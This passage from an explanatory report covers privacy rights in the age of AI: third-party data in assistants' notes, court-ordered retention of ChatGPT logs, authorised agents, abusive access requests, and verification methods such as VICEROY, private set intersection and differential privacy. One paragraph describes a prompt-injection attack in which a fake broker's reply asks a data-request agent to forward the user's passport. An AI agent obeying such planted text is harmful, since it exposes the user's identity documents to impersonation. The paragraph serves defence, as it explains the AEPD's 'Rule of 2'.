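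The worst arrangement is a private account used for work. If Declan puts notes about Orla's performance into his own assistant, the firm may well be responsible for them, because he made them as part of his job. But the firm cannot search his account and may not even know it exists. The AEPD warns about employees who build their own agents outside their organisation's policies.

### When a colleague asks for access

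Suppose the assistant belongs to the firm, and Orla asks the firm for everything it holds about her. A search of Declan's work account finds a four-sentence note.

| Sentence in the note | Whom it is about | What the firm should probably do |
|---|---|---|
| "Orla missed the Carrick deadline twice." | Orla | Disclose it |
| "She finds driving painful since her second operation." | Orla | Disclose it |
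| "I would rather not work with her again." | Orla and Declan | Weigh her interest against his |
| "I have an interview at another firm on Friday." | Declan | Leave it out |

Article 15(4) of the GDPR limits the right to a copy where a copy would harm other people's rights and freedoms, and the CNIL also applies this limit to training data. The GDPR's preamble adds that the limit should not lead a controller to withhold everything. The firm can remove the third sentence and still send the first two. Removing only Declan's name from the third would do little to hide his identity if he is the only person who worked with Orla in Carrick. Orla has a strong reason to see that sentence if it influenced a decision to move her to another project, but the firm would have a strong reason to withhold it if Declan had instead been drafting a harassment complaint.

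Orla's request might also cover the instructions Declan typed. According to the AEPD, prompts that trigger operations on personal data could be the subject of a "duly justified" access request. This wording leaves open whether Orla could see the exact question or only learn that somebody had asked one.

Now suppose that the assistant is a consumer product with millions of users, and Orla writes to its provider. To give a full answer, the provider would have to search all those users' private notes and conversations for her name, and read enough of them to rule out other people with the same name. Even a short answer such as "One of our users has stored notes about you" could do damage, because she might be able to guess who the user was.

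A stricter identity check would not solve this. Orla's former husband could request data about himself under his own name, with a genuine passport. If Orla has told her assistant that she is afraid of him and which evenings she spends at her sister's, the assistant's notes are partly about him. He would be entitled to ask, and an honest answer could put her in danger.

The law doesn't fit this case well. Article 11 hardly fits a provider that can search for a name. The limit in Article 15(4) refers to the right to a copy, so a requester could argue that the provider must still confirm whether it holds data about them. Regulators have not worked through the case either. The ICO acknowledges that personal assistants may hold information about people the user deals with, but its January 2026 report is expressly not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*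 points out. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls Spain's authority the first in Europe to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines on scraping, summarised in Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, concern training data.

The provider should not search private histories for a stranger's name just because the stranger asks. The search would intrude on every user, and most people expect what they tell an assistant to stay private. The provider can explain to Orla in general terms that the notes an assistant keeps for its user may mention other people. It should do more if it uses those notes outside the user's account, for instance to train a model or to answer somebody else, because they are then no longer one person's private notes. The drawback is that Orla cannot correct a false note in Declan's private assistant, and will probably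 learn of it only if the assistant repeats it in a message to someone.

### The ChatGPT logs

Users have little control over their own conversations once a court orders a company to keep them. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over its use of their articles, argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls would be especially likely to delete the evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI made no commitment to do so. On 13 May, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

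The order covered consumer accounts and many business customers, but not the versions of ChatGPT for large workplaces and universities, or customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing anything. A few users tried to intervene, but according to *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats*, the court rejected their requests because they were not parties to the case.

The parties later agreed to end the duty from 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI keeps the logs it had already saved, except those from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also has to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers named. So if people in Sacramento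 and Paris deleted similar chats in June 2025, OpenAI could go on storing only the Sacramento chat. OpenAI says a small legal and security team controls the saved data and may use it only to meet legal obligations.

The second dispute concerned chats that nobody had deleted. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and the publishers wanted a sample of 20 million. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample, and in December refused to reconsider, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. OpenAI had offered to find and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the rejection of that offer on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator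 must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Users' privacy depended on the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifiers and a protective order restricting how the lawyers could use the logs. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), Stein thought that people who voluntarily type messages into ChatGPT have a weaker privacy interest than people whose phone calls are secretly recorded.

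Twenty million is a small share of the total but not a negligible one for a regular user. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and drew the sample at random, each had a chance of one in 1,000 of inclusion. For someone with 1,000 conversations, the chance that at least one was in the sample would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose Orla is that user, and one of her chats begins "I was the passenger when our car left the road near Carrick on 3 March 2019". Even without her name and account number, anyone who knows about the crash can identify her. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical article, gives a similar reason for doubting that OpenAI can make chats anonymous. The protective order lowers the risk that the lawyers will try to identify her, but the identifying details are still in the text.

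She can still ask OpenAI for the original conversation, which is stored in her account under her name. It is harder to find out whether the sample includes it. If OpenAI kept a table connecting the sample to the originals, it could look her up. If it destroyed the table, it could still search the sample for a distinctive sentence from her original chat. A claim under Article 11 that it cannot identify her would therefore be weak while the original exists. If she has deleted the original, she would have to remember a sentence and supply it. That would give OpenAI new identifying information about a record from which it had removed her name, so she may reasonably prefer not to find out whether her conversation is in the sample.

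Removing the chat from the sample is less realistic, because the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for legal claims, and OpenAI cannot delete the publishers' copy. A person who appears only in somebody else's chat is even worse off. If Declan wrote about Orla and OpenAI replaced her name with a label, a search for "Orla Brandt" would find nothing, even though a colleague who read the passage would recognise her.

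### Letting an agent send the request

Californians can have a person or company, called an authorised agent, make requests on their behalf. For requests to know, correct or delete, the CCPA regulations let a business ask the agent for the consumer's signed permission. The business may also ask the consumer to verify her identity directly or confirm that she gave permission, unless the agent holds a power of attorney. For an opt-out, the business may ask for signed permission but may not require direct contact with the consumer. Honda was fined in 2025 partly for requiring this.

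The ICO stresses that AI agents are not legal entities. If Orla runs software on her own computer that fills in a deletion form, the simplest view is that she is making the request. If a company runs the agent and writes to businesses for her, that company is the authorised agent and must be able to prove that she gave permission. A business that receives a message reading "I am Orla Brandt's assistant" needs to know which case applies so that it knows who is answerable if the message is false.

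Paid services such as DeleteMe and Incogni already send requests to data brokers for their customers. In their review of earlier research, van Kempen and colleagues cite a test of ten such services, none of which was fully effective. They also point out that the customer gives her personal information to one more company, which could suffer a breach or sell the data. An agent that deals with hundreds of brokers may need her old addresses, phone numbers and email accounts, her signature and, for some brokers, an identity document. A thief could use this information to impersonate her. California's regulations require authorised agents to protect it and not to use it for unrelated purposes.

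AI agents carry a risk that ordinary removal services do not, called prompt injection. Someone can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text may follow them. As a minimum safeguard, the AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2", under which an agent may do at most two of three things at once: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive information and act without supervision. An agent for data requests can easily do all three, because it reads replies from brokers, holds a copy of Orla's passport and sends emails by itself. A dishonest broker, or somebody posing as one, could reply that her request will succeed as soon as the agent forwards the passport. Keeping the passport where the agent can't reach it until she approves each use would remove most of the danger, and each approval would take her a few seconds.

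Companies could ask for fewer documents if agents had better proof of permission. If Orla has an account with a company, she can log in and give the agent a limited digital key, much as people already let one app read the calendar in another. A useful key would name the agent, the company and the right being exercised, and would expire after a month. It might let the agent request deletion of her data but not a copy of her file. The company could check the key automatically, and she could cancel it without changing her password. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has developed an open standard, the Data Rights Protocol, under which authorised agents send requests as digitally signed messages.

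A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the request, but not that the key belongs to Orla Brandt of Mill Lane. Where she has no account, as with the developer that scraped the newspaper page, someone the developer trusts would have to vouch that the key is hers, or she would need a credential that proves the relevant facts without a full identity document.

### When requests become excessive

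The requests that van Kempen and colleagues sent to data brokers by hand took about four minutes each. Software can send them unattended, which leaves the work to the recipient. If a company gets 20 access requests a month and spends half an hour on each, it spends 10 hours a month on them. If agents raise the number to 2,000, the work grows to 1,000 hours, a full-time job for six people.

Companies can use their own agents to answer requests. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* suggests that these could sort incoming requests, search for the relevant records and track deadlines, but warns that organisations must not send people information the agent has invented. An invented record in an access reply would be particularly harmful, since the requester cannot check it against the files. The ICO also wants to see agents that manage people's privacy for them, so it is unlikely to regard a request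 as suspect just because software wrote it.

Article 12(5) of the GDPR allows a controller to charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act if a person's requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", particularly because they are repetitive. The controller has to prove that the requests meet this standard. The test applies to each person's requests separately, so a company cannot refuse someone's request because many other people used the same agent that month. It would have a better argument if a badly configured agent sent the same person's request again every day.

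In March 2026 the EU Court of Justice decided that even a first access request can be excessive. According to DLA Piper's *CJEU rules that a single DSAR can be refused as abusive* (2026), an Austrian man subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for access to his data less than two weeks later. The optician refused, and he sought damages. The company argued that he habitually signed up to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation.

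In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a controller claiming an access request is abusive must show that the person made it with an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for a claim, and not to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. The controller may point to public information that the person has sent many requests to different companies and followed them with compensation claims. datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive* predicts that abuse will be hard to prove under this test. The court also held that people can get compensation for a violation of the right of access. The damage can include uncertainty about whether a company has processed their data, provided that they actually suffered this damage and their own conduct was not its main cause.

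An agent that asks 400 brokers what they hold about Orla because she wants to know would pass this test, but one that subscribes her to 400 newsletters to sue whichever companies reply late to her requests would not. Since both agents send 400 similar letters, a company has to look into the requester's past to tell them apart, and companies may be tempted to share lists of people they consider abusive. Defending against false claims could therefore lead companies to collect more data about everyone who asks.

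The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would go further than the court. A controller could treat an access request as abusive if the person makes it "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive. noyb has objected that an employer could then refuse a worker who wants records of her hours for a pay dispute. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that people do not have to give reasons for an access request, and that a dental patient could have his records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist.

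CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, finds the criticism partly overstated, but still recommends changing the amendment so that people can use access to challenge what AI systems do. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, though CERRE attributes the views only to the report's authors. The recommendation is sensible, because the proposed wording treats having another purpose as bad faith. Suppose Orla thinks the firm took her off a project because of her wrist, and asks for the notes in Declan's work assistant to use in an employment claim. She also wants to know what the assistant recorded about her health and whether it is true, and she has no other way to find out. Lawmakers could write the court's requirement of abusive intention into Article 12(5), which would protect companies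 from the newsletter scheme without giving her employer a reason to refuse.

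## Honouring a request while learning less about the requester

For many requests, the controller only has to know whether certain records came from the person asking. That takes less information than establishing who the person is, which is what an identity check usually does. Suppose Orla Brandt asks a chatbot about her crash without logging in, and a week later wants the provider to delete the conversation. The provider needs evidence that she typed the question, but it doesn't need her name. A passport wouldn't show that she typed it, and would attach her legal name to a conversation that had none.

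Several methods provide this narrower kind of proof or avoid the need for it. They differ in what Orla has to supply, what the controller learns and how they fail.

### Logging in

If Orla has an account, she supplies her password and the controller learns nothing new about her, even if she registered under a made-up name. Singh and Cobbe argue that the login for an access request should be at least as secure as the ordinary login, and sometimes more so, because the archive she receives may include messages she has deleted and contacts she has blocked.

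The method fails if someone else gets into Orla's account, for example on a shared computer where she forgot to log out. A confirmation link sent to her registered email address stops an intruder who cannot read her email. One social media platform that Singh and Cobbe tried emailed the account holder a warning as soon as somebody requested the archive. But the archive was ready about 19 minutes later, and anyone logged in to the account could download it. If Orla read the warning that evening, it would be too late, so the platform should not release the archive until she clicks a link. It could also encrypt the archive with a password she chooses, which would give some protection if the file later leaked.

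### IP addresses and cookies as proof

A website can recognise visitors who have no account by their IP address or by a cookie. An IP address is the number that directs internet traffic to a device or network. A cookie is a short text that the site stores in the visitor's browser and gets back on each visit. The visitor can look up both, so she could quote them as evidence that the site's records are about her.

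For *Why IP-based Subject Access Requests Are Denied?*, Adhatarao, Lauradoux and Santos (2021) asked 109 organisations for all data connected with the IP addresses they had used to visit the organisations' websites. Most of the public bodies among them were data protection authorities. None of the 109 supplied any data.

| Response | Companies | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 26 | 21 |
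| "We have nothing about you" | 7 | 23 |
| No account found | 20 | 0 |
| An IP address does not identify one person | 4 | 0 |
| Other, generally a demand for more identification | 5 | 3 |

Not all of these organisations rejected the proof. Some reported having no data, which may have been true, because their privacy policies said they anonymised IP addresses or did not collect them. Ten others gave the same answer although their policies mentioned processing IP addresses. The 20 companies that found no account had apparently searched for the sender's email address and ignored the IP addresses.

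Adhatarao and colleagues had expected their requests to fail, and they defend refusal on security grounds. Several people can share an IP address, and an address can pass from one household to another, so a requester can't prove that she was using it. If Orla quoted her office's address, a website might send her Declan Moore's browsing history. One advertising company told the researchers that their addresses were in its logs but that many devices had used them. Even this reply leaked information, because the researchers could have submitted anybody's address. The same reply from a support group for alcoholics could reveal something very private.

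Adhatarao and colleagues suggest that internet providers could certify that one person used an IP address during a given period. They asked a provider for such a certificate and never got an answer.

Cookies worked much better. For *The Unwanted Sharing Economy*, Urban, Tatang and colleagues (2018) sent 36 online advertising companies the cookie values each had stored in the researchers' browser. Thirty-two (89%) replied within the legal period, and 21 (58%) finished dealing with the request. Thirteen of those 21 sent data, seven said they had none, and one refused because it could not verify the requester. In a second round three months later, eight sent data and 13 said they had none.

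Most companies asked for only the cookie, but in the first round the researchers also had to send six copies of an identity document and sign four affidavits (sworn statements). Urban and colleagues report that the companies demanding a document did not explain how it would show whose cookie it was. An affidavit is more relevant because it discourages people from lying about the cookie, but it still gives the company a name it did not have.

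These requests were made in the first months of the GDPR, so the rates may have changed, but there is a plausible reason for the difference between the two studies: a cookie usually identifies one browser, while an IP address may be shared by a whole office. Controllers seem willing to do without a name if the identifier is specific enough.

### A key created when the data is collected

A cookie alone is still weak proof, as Jordan, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) explain in *VICEROY*. Some cookies contain guessable values, such as an email address or the time of a visit. The browser also sends the cookie to the site repeatedly, which gives thieves many chances to steal it. Anyone who has the cookie could request all the data attached to it.

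The VICEROY protocol adds a digital signature, which requires two linked keys. A private key produces signatures, and a public key lets anyone check them but not produce them. Here is how Orla could use the protocol with the chatbot if she keeps her private key on a small USB device.

1. The USB device generates a master private key, which never leaves it. From this key it derives a public key for her laptop.

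2. Orla opens the chatbot without logging in, and the site sets a cookie as usual. Her laptop derives a new public key P for this session and sends it to the site with the cookie.

3. The site signs a hash of the cookie and P together, and sends back the result, called a wrapper:

   W = Sign_site(H(cookie, P))

The wrapper proves that the site connected this cookie with this key. The laptop checks and stores the wrapper.

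4. A week later, Orla selects the session in her browser and chooses deletion. The laptop writes a request that includes the time and a random number. She presses a button on the USB device, which derives the private key that matches P and signs the request:

   σ = Sign_Orla(H(request, cookie))

5. The laptop sends the site the request, the cookie, P, W and σ.

6. The site checks its own signature on W, and then uses P to check σ. It rejects requests older than a limit it has set, such as 12 hours, and any random number it has already seen, so nobody can copy Orla's request and send it again. If everything is in order, it deletes the conversation.

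The site learns that whoever started the session wants the conversation deleted, but not her name. Because every session has a different public key, the site cannot tell from the keys that two sessions were hers.

Orla might have thousands of sessions, but she needs to protect only one private key. In simplified form, the laptop and the USB device calculate the keys for session number j as

P_j = P₀ + t_j·G  and  p_j = p₀ + t_j

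where P₀ is the laptop's public key, p₀ is the matching private key, G is a fixed public value, and t_j is a number that both devices can calculate from the laptop's key data and j. Multiplying by G is easy, but nobody can feasibly reverse it. The laptop can therefore produce each session's public key P_j without being able to sign anything, while the USB device can also produce the private key p_j. The second equation also reveals a danger. A thief who had a single p_j and the laptop's key data could subtract t_j to get p₀, and then sign requests for every session on that laptop. For this reason, the private keys stay inside the USB device.

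Jordan and colleagues built a prototype and measured its cost, leaving out network delays:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Deriving a session key, then creating, checking and storing the wrapper | About 50 milliseconds, in the background |
| Signing a request on the USB device | About 1.36 seconds |
| Checking the request on the server | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Data transferred | 1.10 kB for the wrapper and 1.27 kB for the request |
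| Storage on the user's side for a year | 22.61 MB, assuming 163 new sessions a day |

This overhead is trivial, since the only noticeable delay comes when Orla makes a request. Jordan and colleagues also used software that checks security protocols to prove that nobody can forge or reuse a request as long as the signatures are secure. They argued separately that a site cannot link requests through the messages themselves. But if Orla sends ten requests from the same IP address within a minute, the site can guess they come from one person. Malware on her laptop could replace her public key with its own when the site creates the wrapper. On a shared device such as a family television, the signature shows which device made the request but not whose viewing history it covers.

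For access requests, Jordan and colleagues suggest adding private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a record without revealing to the server which record was fetched. The technique may require sending a very large amount of data, and it does not solve the problem for deletion, because the server can see which record has disappeared.

Lauradoux points out that a company could ask for a phone number at registration solely to verify later requests, but the GDPR discourages keeping personal data for that purpose. VICEROY mostly avoids this conflict because the user keeps the wrapper and the site has no extra contact details to store. The greater obstacle to using VICEROY is that the site has to take part before anyone makes a request. A company that would rather not answer requests has little reason to issue wrappers, though one that pays staff to examine passports might save money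 by doing so.

### Credentials that prove one fact

A controller sometimes has good reason to check a name or age, for example before it sends out copies of every page about Orla Brandt. A digital credential, a set of facts about her signed by a government, would be much harder to forge than a scanned passport and could reveal less.

Orla can use salted hashes to reveal less about herself. The government adds a different random string to each fact about her, hashes each combination, and signs the list of hashes. To prove only her name, Orla shows the developer the signed list, her name and its random string. The developer hashes the name and string together and finds the result on the list. It cannot guess her address from the other hashes because it does not have their random strings.

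But the signature is the same every time she uses the credential, so two companies that compare records could tell that they had dealt with the same person. Slides from HPI, a German computing institute, describe a partial solution in which the government issues her a batch of credentials, each with its own signature, to use with different companies. This is costly, and it does not help if the government and a company compare their records.

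Anonymous credentials avoid the problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A simple version proves that Orla knows a secret number x when everybody knows y = gˣ, calculated in a system where nobody can feasibly work back from y to x. She chooses a random number r and sends t = gʳ. The developer replies with an unpredictable number c, she answers with s = r + cx, and the developer checks that

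gˢ = t · yᶜ

The two sides agree because g^(r + cx) = gʳ · (gˣ)ᶜ. A cheat who doesn't know x could prepare an answer for one value of c, but would almost certainly receive a different value. Because Orla never reveals r, the developer cannot work out x from s.

A more elaborate proof of this kind can show that Orla has a valid government signature on certain facts without revealing either. For the newspaper page, she could prove that her name is Orla Brandt and that she was born between 4 March 1966 and 3 March 1967, which would make her 52 on the day of the crash. The developer would not learn her exact birthday or see a reusable document.

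The European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for documents such as identity cards and driving licences, could bring digital credentials into general use. EU law requires every member state to offer one. People will not have to use it, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page by Estonia's information system authority (RIA). The law bars credential issuers from obtaining data that would let them track people's transactions, unless the user agrees. It also requires technology that ensures unlinkability. Slides by the cryptographer Lehmann show that the English text originally said "unlikeability", which the EU corrected in April 2025.

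The technical design uses salted hashes and ordinary signatures. A presentation published by IACR, an association of cryptographers, lists unlinkability between the issuer and the company as impossible under this design. The current design therefore falls short of the legal requirement, although zero-knowledge proofs could provide unlinkability.

Most governments are also running late for the 24 December 2026 deadline for wallets. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three countries had delivered one. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that by early December a Latvian official thought practically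 no country would be on time. The two accounts may differ because a government can release an app before anyone certifies it, and the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'* (2026). Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track.

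A developer therefore cannot rely on the wallet yet. Lauradoux suggests using public electronic identification to verify requests from people in the EU, but notes that controllers would need another method for everyone else. Electronic identification also would not stop the attacker he worries about most, since a government that can issue a real passport in a dissident's name could presumably issue a digital credential too.

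### Comparing lists without showing them

California's deletion platform gives data brokers a list of hashed phone numbers, which anyone can reverse in seconds by hashing guessed numbers and looking for matches. Private set intersection could let a broker find the people whose data it must delete without getting a list that it can test guesses against on its own.

Suppose the platform's opt-out list contains Daniel Walsh and Maria Garcia, and a broker's file contains Daniel and Sam Lee. Both sides use the same public rule to convert each phone number into a smaller number, here 5 for Daniel, 12 for Maria and 20 for Sam. Each side then raises numbers to a secret power, 3 for the platform and 7 for the broker, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. For Daniel, the platform calculates 5³ = 125, which leaves 24.

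| Person | Starting number | After the platform's power | After the broker's power | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, in both lists | 5 | 24 | 52 | 16 |
| Maria, only on the opt-out list | 12 | 11 | – | 29 |
| Sam, only in the broker's file | 20 | – | 33 | 82 |

1. The platform sends the broker 24 and 11. The broker applies its own power and gets 16 and 29.

2. The broker sends the platform 52 and 33. The platform applies its power and returns 16 and 82 in the same order.

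3. The broker sees 16 in both sets of results. Because 16 came from its first record, it knows that it must delete Daniel.

The method works because the powers can be applied in either order: (x³)⁷ and (x⁷)³ are both x²¹. The broker learns that the opt-out list has one other entry, but not that it is Maria's. The platform never learns that the broker has a record of Sam. Anyone could undo powers this small by trial and error, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

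A dishonest broker could still add invented phone numbers to its file to find out whether they are on the list. But it would have to send every guess to the platform, which could refuse a suspiciously large file. The disadvantage is that honest brokers could no longer save the list and check new records themselves. They would have to repeat the exchange each time they bought data.

An AI developer could offer a similar check, so that Orla could find out whether her email address is in the training data without revealing it. But if the result goes only to her, the developer cannot delete anything until she discloses the address. Her former husband could also check her address, because private set intersection hides the search term without verifying who is searching. The check normally finds only exact matches, so it would miss a misspelled version of her address.

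### Fingerprints made on the person's own device

Some requests would require people to send a company the thing they want to keep private. StopNCII, a free service from the British charity SWGfL, avoids this for adults whose intimate pictures someone has shared online or threatened to share. The user selects the picture on her own phone or computer, where software calculates a fingerprint of it. She sends only the fingerprint, and gets a case number and PIN to track the case. Participating companies, including Meta and TikTok, look for matching pictures on their platforms and check whether the matches break their rules.

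Unlike the hashes that California uses, the fingerprint changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. PDQ, Meta's fingerprint for photos, has 256 bits, and the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures usually differ in about half of them. A company that treats a difference of up to 31 bits as a match would catch a resized copy that differs in 10 bits but miss a heavily cropped one that differs in 90.

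AI developers could compare their images with such a list before training and leave out the matches without learning who is in them. This would help someone who still has the picture, but not Orla, who has nothing to fingerprint because a stranger took the photo of her at a concert. Someone could also make a false report, such as a politician submitting an embarrassing news photo. A person reviewing the match on a social network would notice, but a developer that filters billions of images automatically might not. Still, losing one news photo from a training dataset would do little harm.

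The fingerprints need protection too, because generative software can reconstruct a rough likeness of a picture from some kinds of fingerprint. Private set intersection could help by letting companies check for matches without holding the whole list.

### Data that someone else published

Most of these methods rely on a link between the requester and the data that somebody made when the data was collected or that the requester can recreate. A password connects Orla to her account, and a wrapper connects her to a session. When a developer scrapes the newspaper's report of her crash, her browser exchanges nothing with the developer, so there is no such link, and better cryptography cannot create one later.

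Pages that Orla controls are an exception. If she wants the developer to delete everything it took from her blog, the developer can send her a random code and ask her to post it there. Companies already use this method to check who runs a website. Posting the code shows that she controls the blog without revealing her name, and the method would also work for a forum account under a username. It fails if she has lost the password or the forum has closed. It can also mislead the developer if somebody else has since taken over the web address or username.

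A credential is the best of these methods for the newspaper page, but it proves only Orla's name and age. If a page gives only the name "Daniel Walsh", a credential would show that the requester is one of the 200 men with that name in the dataset, but not that the page is about him. The developer still has to match the records using other facts.

### Protection that needs no request

Developers can also protect people without identifying them. This helps people who would never write to a developer, but it gives Orla less control over what happens to her data.

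A developer can remove names and other identifying details before training. The report of the crash might then become "[NAME], 52, of [PLACE], was driving when her car left the road". A model trained on this version would not learn from it that Orla was the driver. But software that detects names misses some of them, and a person's neighbours may recognise her from what remains. If the developer also deletes the original, it can no longer show Orla what it collected, and she can't have the sentence corrected because the developer can't connect it to her. The error remains, although it does her much less harm without her name.

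Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the model. Let D be the dataset with Orla's page and D′ the same dataset without it. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much the page can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε gives more protection.

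To achieve this, the developer changes the ordinary training step. It calculates separately how each example in a batch would shift the parameters, shrinks any shift above a fixed size, sums the shifts, and adds random noise before updating the model. The noise is large enough to hide whether any one example was included, but the model can still learn what many examples have in common, such as grammar and widely reported facts.

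For an example of the protection, suppose that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer used Orla's page, which means odds of 1 to 9. If ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore, examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72:

(2.72 × 1/9) / (1 + 2.72 × 1/9) ≈ 23%

So even the best membership inference test could not raise the suspicion above 23%. If the dataset contains four copies of the page, the factor becomes e⁴, or about 55, and the limit rises to 86%. Removing the duplicates first brings the limit back to 23%, but this is harder when articles tell the same story in different words.

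The noise also makes models less capable. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy. It guarantees an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens, and Google described its performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Developers of general chatbots are unlikely to accept this loss voluntarily, but it may be acceptable for a model trained on medical records.

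Strong differential privacy does not remove the newspaper page from the dataset or change Orla's rights over that copy. The developer has still used the page, so her objection remains unanswered. If dozens of newspapers repeated the mistake, the model could learn it from their combined coverage. The model could also output a guess that she was the driver, because differential privacy limits what it retains about her but does not make its output true.

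General output rules, such as refusing to describe private individuals, work better against false statements because they block guesses as well as memorised information. But Orla would still have to make a request to find out what the dataset or the model contains.

The table compares what each method can do for someone who wants to use a particular right.

| Method | Access | Correction | Erasure | Opt-out |
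|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Yes, for the account | Yes, for the account | Yes, for the account | Yes, for the account |
| Key created at collection (VICEROY) | Yes, for the session | Yes, for the session | Yes, for the session | For the session's data, but not for later sessions |
| Code posted on a page she controls | Yes, for that site or account | Yes, for that site or account | Yes, for that site or account | Yes, while she controls it |
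| Digital credential | Verifies her but does not find her records | Proves her name or age, but not most disputed facts | Verifies her but does not find her records | Usually more proof than needed |
| Private set intersection | Shows whether there is an exact match, but supplies no copy | No | Yes, for exact matches the controller can see | Yes, if the controller repeats the check |
| Fingerprint made on her device | No | No | Yes, for close copies of a picture she has | Yes, for close copies of a picture she has |
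| Removing personal data before training | No, and it can make her records harder to find | No, but it can detach an error from her name | Removes only the details it detects | Keeps only the detected details out of training |
| Differential privacy | No | No | No, but it limits what the model retains | No, the developer still uses her data |
| General output rules | No | Block some false answers without correcting them | No | No |

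## Whether rights held by individuals suit large-scale training

Developers can remove names before training, or limit what a model retains, without waiting for anyone to make a request. Such measures could protect millions of people at once. Campaigners, industry groups and legal scholars disagree sharply about how much should still depend on people like Orla Brandt writing letters. Many of their arguments appeared in replies to the ICO's 2024 consultation on generative AI.

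### No release without working rights

The campaign group Privacy International takes the strictest view in *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*. It argues that the major generative models cannot uphold people's rights under British data protection law. It wants companies barred from distributing the models or selling services that rely on them until they offer adequate ways to exercise those rights.

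The case for holding developers to these rights rests on their legal duty to build people's rights into a system from the start. Developers chose to scrape pages without recording whom the pages were about. If that choice excused them from answering people's requests, they could reduce their obligations by keeping worse records. According to the ICO, civil society groups wanted developers to retrain non-compliant models on compliant data. Privacy International doesn't want to leave the work of protecting data to individuals, though, and asks for privacy by default and at least as much protection for personal data as for copyrighted material.

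noyb objects for similar reasons to the Council's AI provision in the Digital Omnibus. In noyb's *AI*, an article from October 2026, it argues that the text would put AI companies' commercial interests above people's rights, even for decades-old data about people who were never their customers.

The best reply is that a strict version of this rule would ban almost every large model, because no developer can guarantee to erase a person from a trained model without retraining it. In *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, G'sell (2025) similarly argues that compliance with the GDPR's accuracy principle appears unattainable, because nobody can prevent a generative model from making errors or systematically correct them afterwards. She blames the law, which predates such models.

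But the accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step", not perfection. That wording weakens both G'sell's conclusion and the case for banning models that make some mistakes. The ICO points out that the right to erasure has limits too, and does not apply if the developer relies on legitimate interest and has an overriding reason to continue. The right to correction has no such exception for a person who can prove the error. Orla, who has a police report, therefore has a stronger claim than someone who wants an accurate page removed.

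Privacy International's position is most convincing where developers have failed to do what they could. A developer can build a searchable index of its training text at modest cost, so a regulator could reasonably refuse to let it train on scraped pages without one. Banning a model because its developer has not solved unlearning would be much harder to justify.

### Rights over answers instead of training data

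Industry groups would apply the rights at a later stage than training. *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2024) asked the ICO to confirm that developers need not structure or index their datasets to tell particular people about their data. CIPL, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, considers output filters an effective way to handle requests. Most developers and industry groups told the ICO much the same. One large developer wanted deployers, the companies that put a model into a product, to take most of the responsibility.

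Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, makes a better argument for this position in an IAPP article. She points out that regulators tell developers to strip personal data from their training text and then expect them to answer requests about what is left. To find a person in that text, a developer would need records that undo some of the anonymisation. Deleting that person's page would not guarantee a different answer from the next model.

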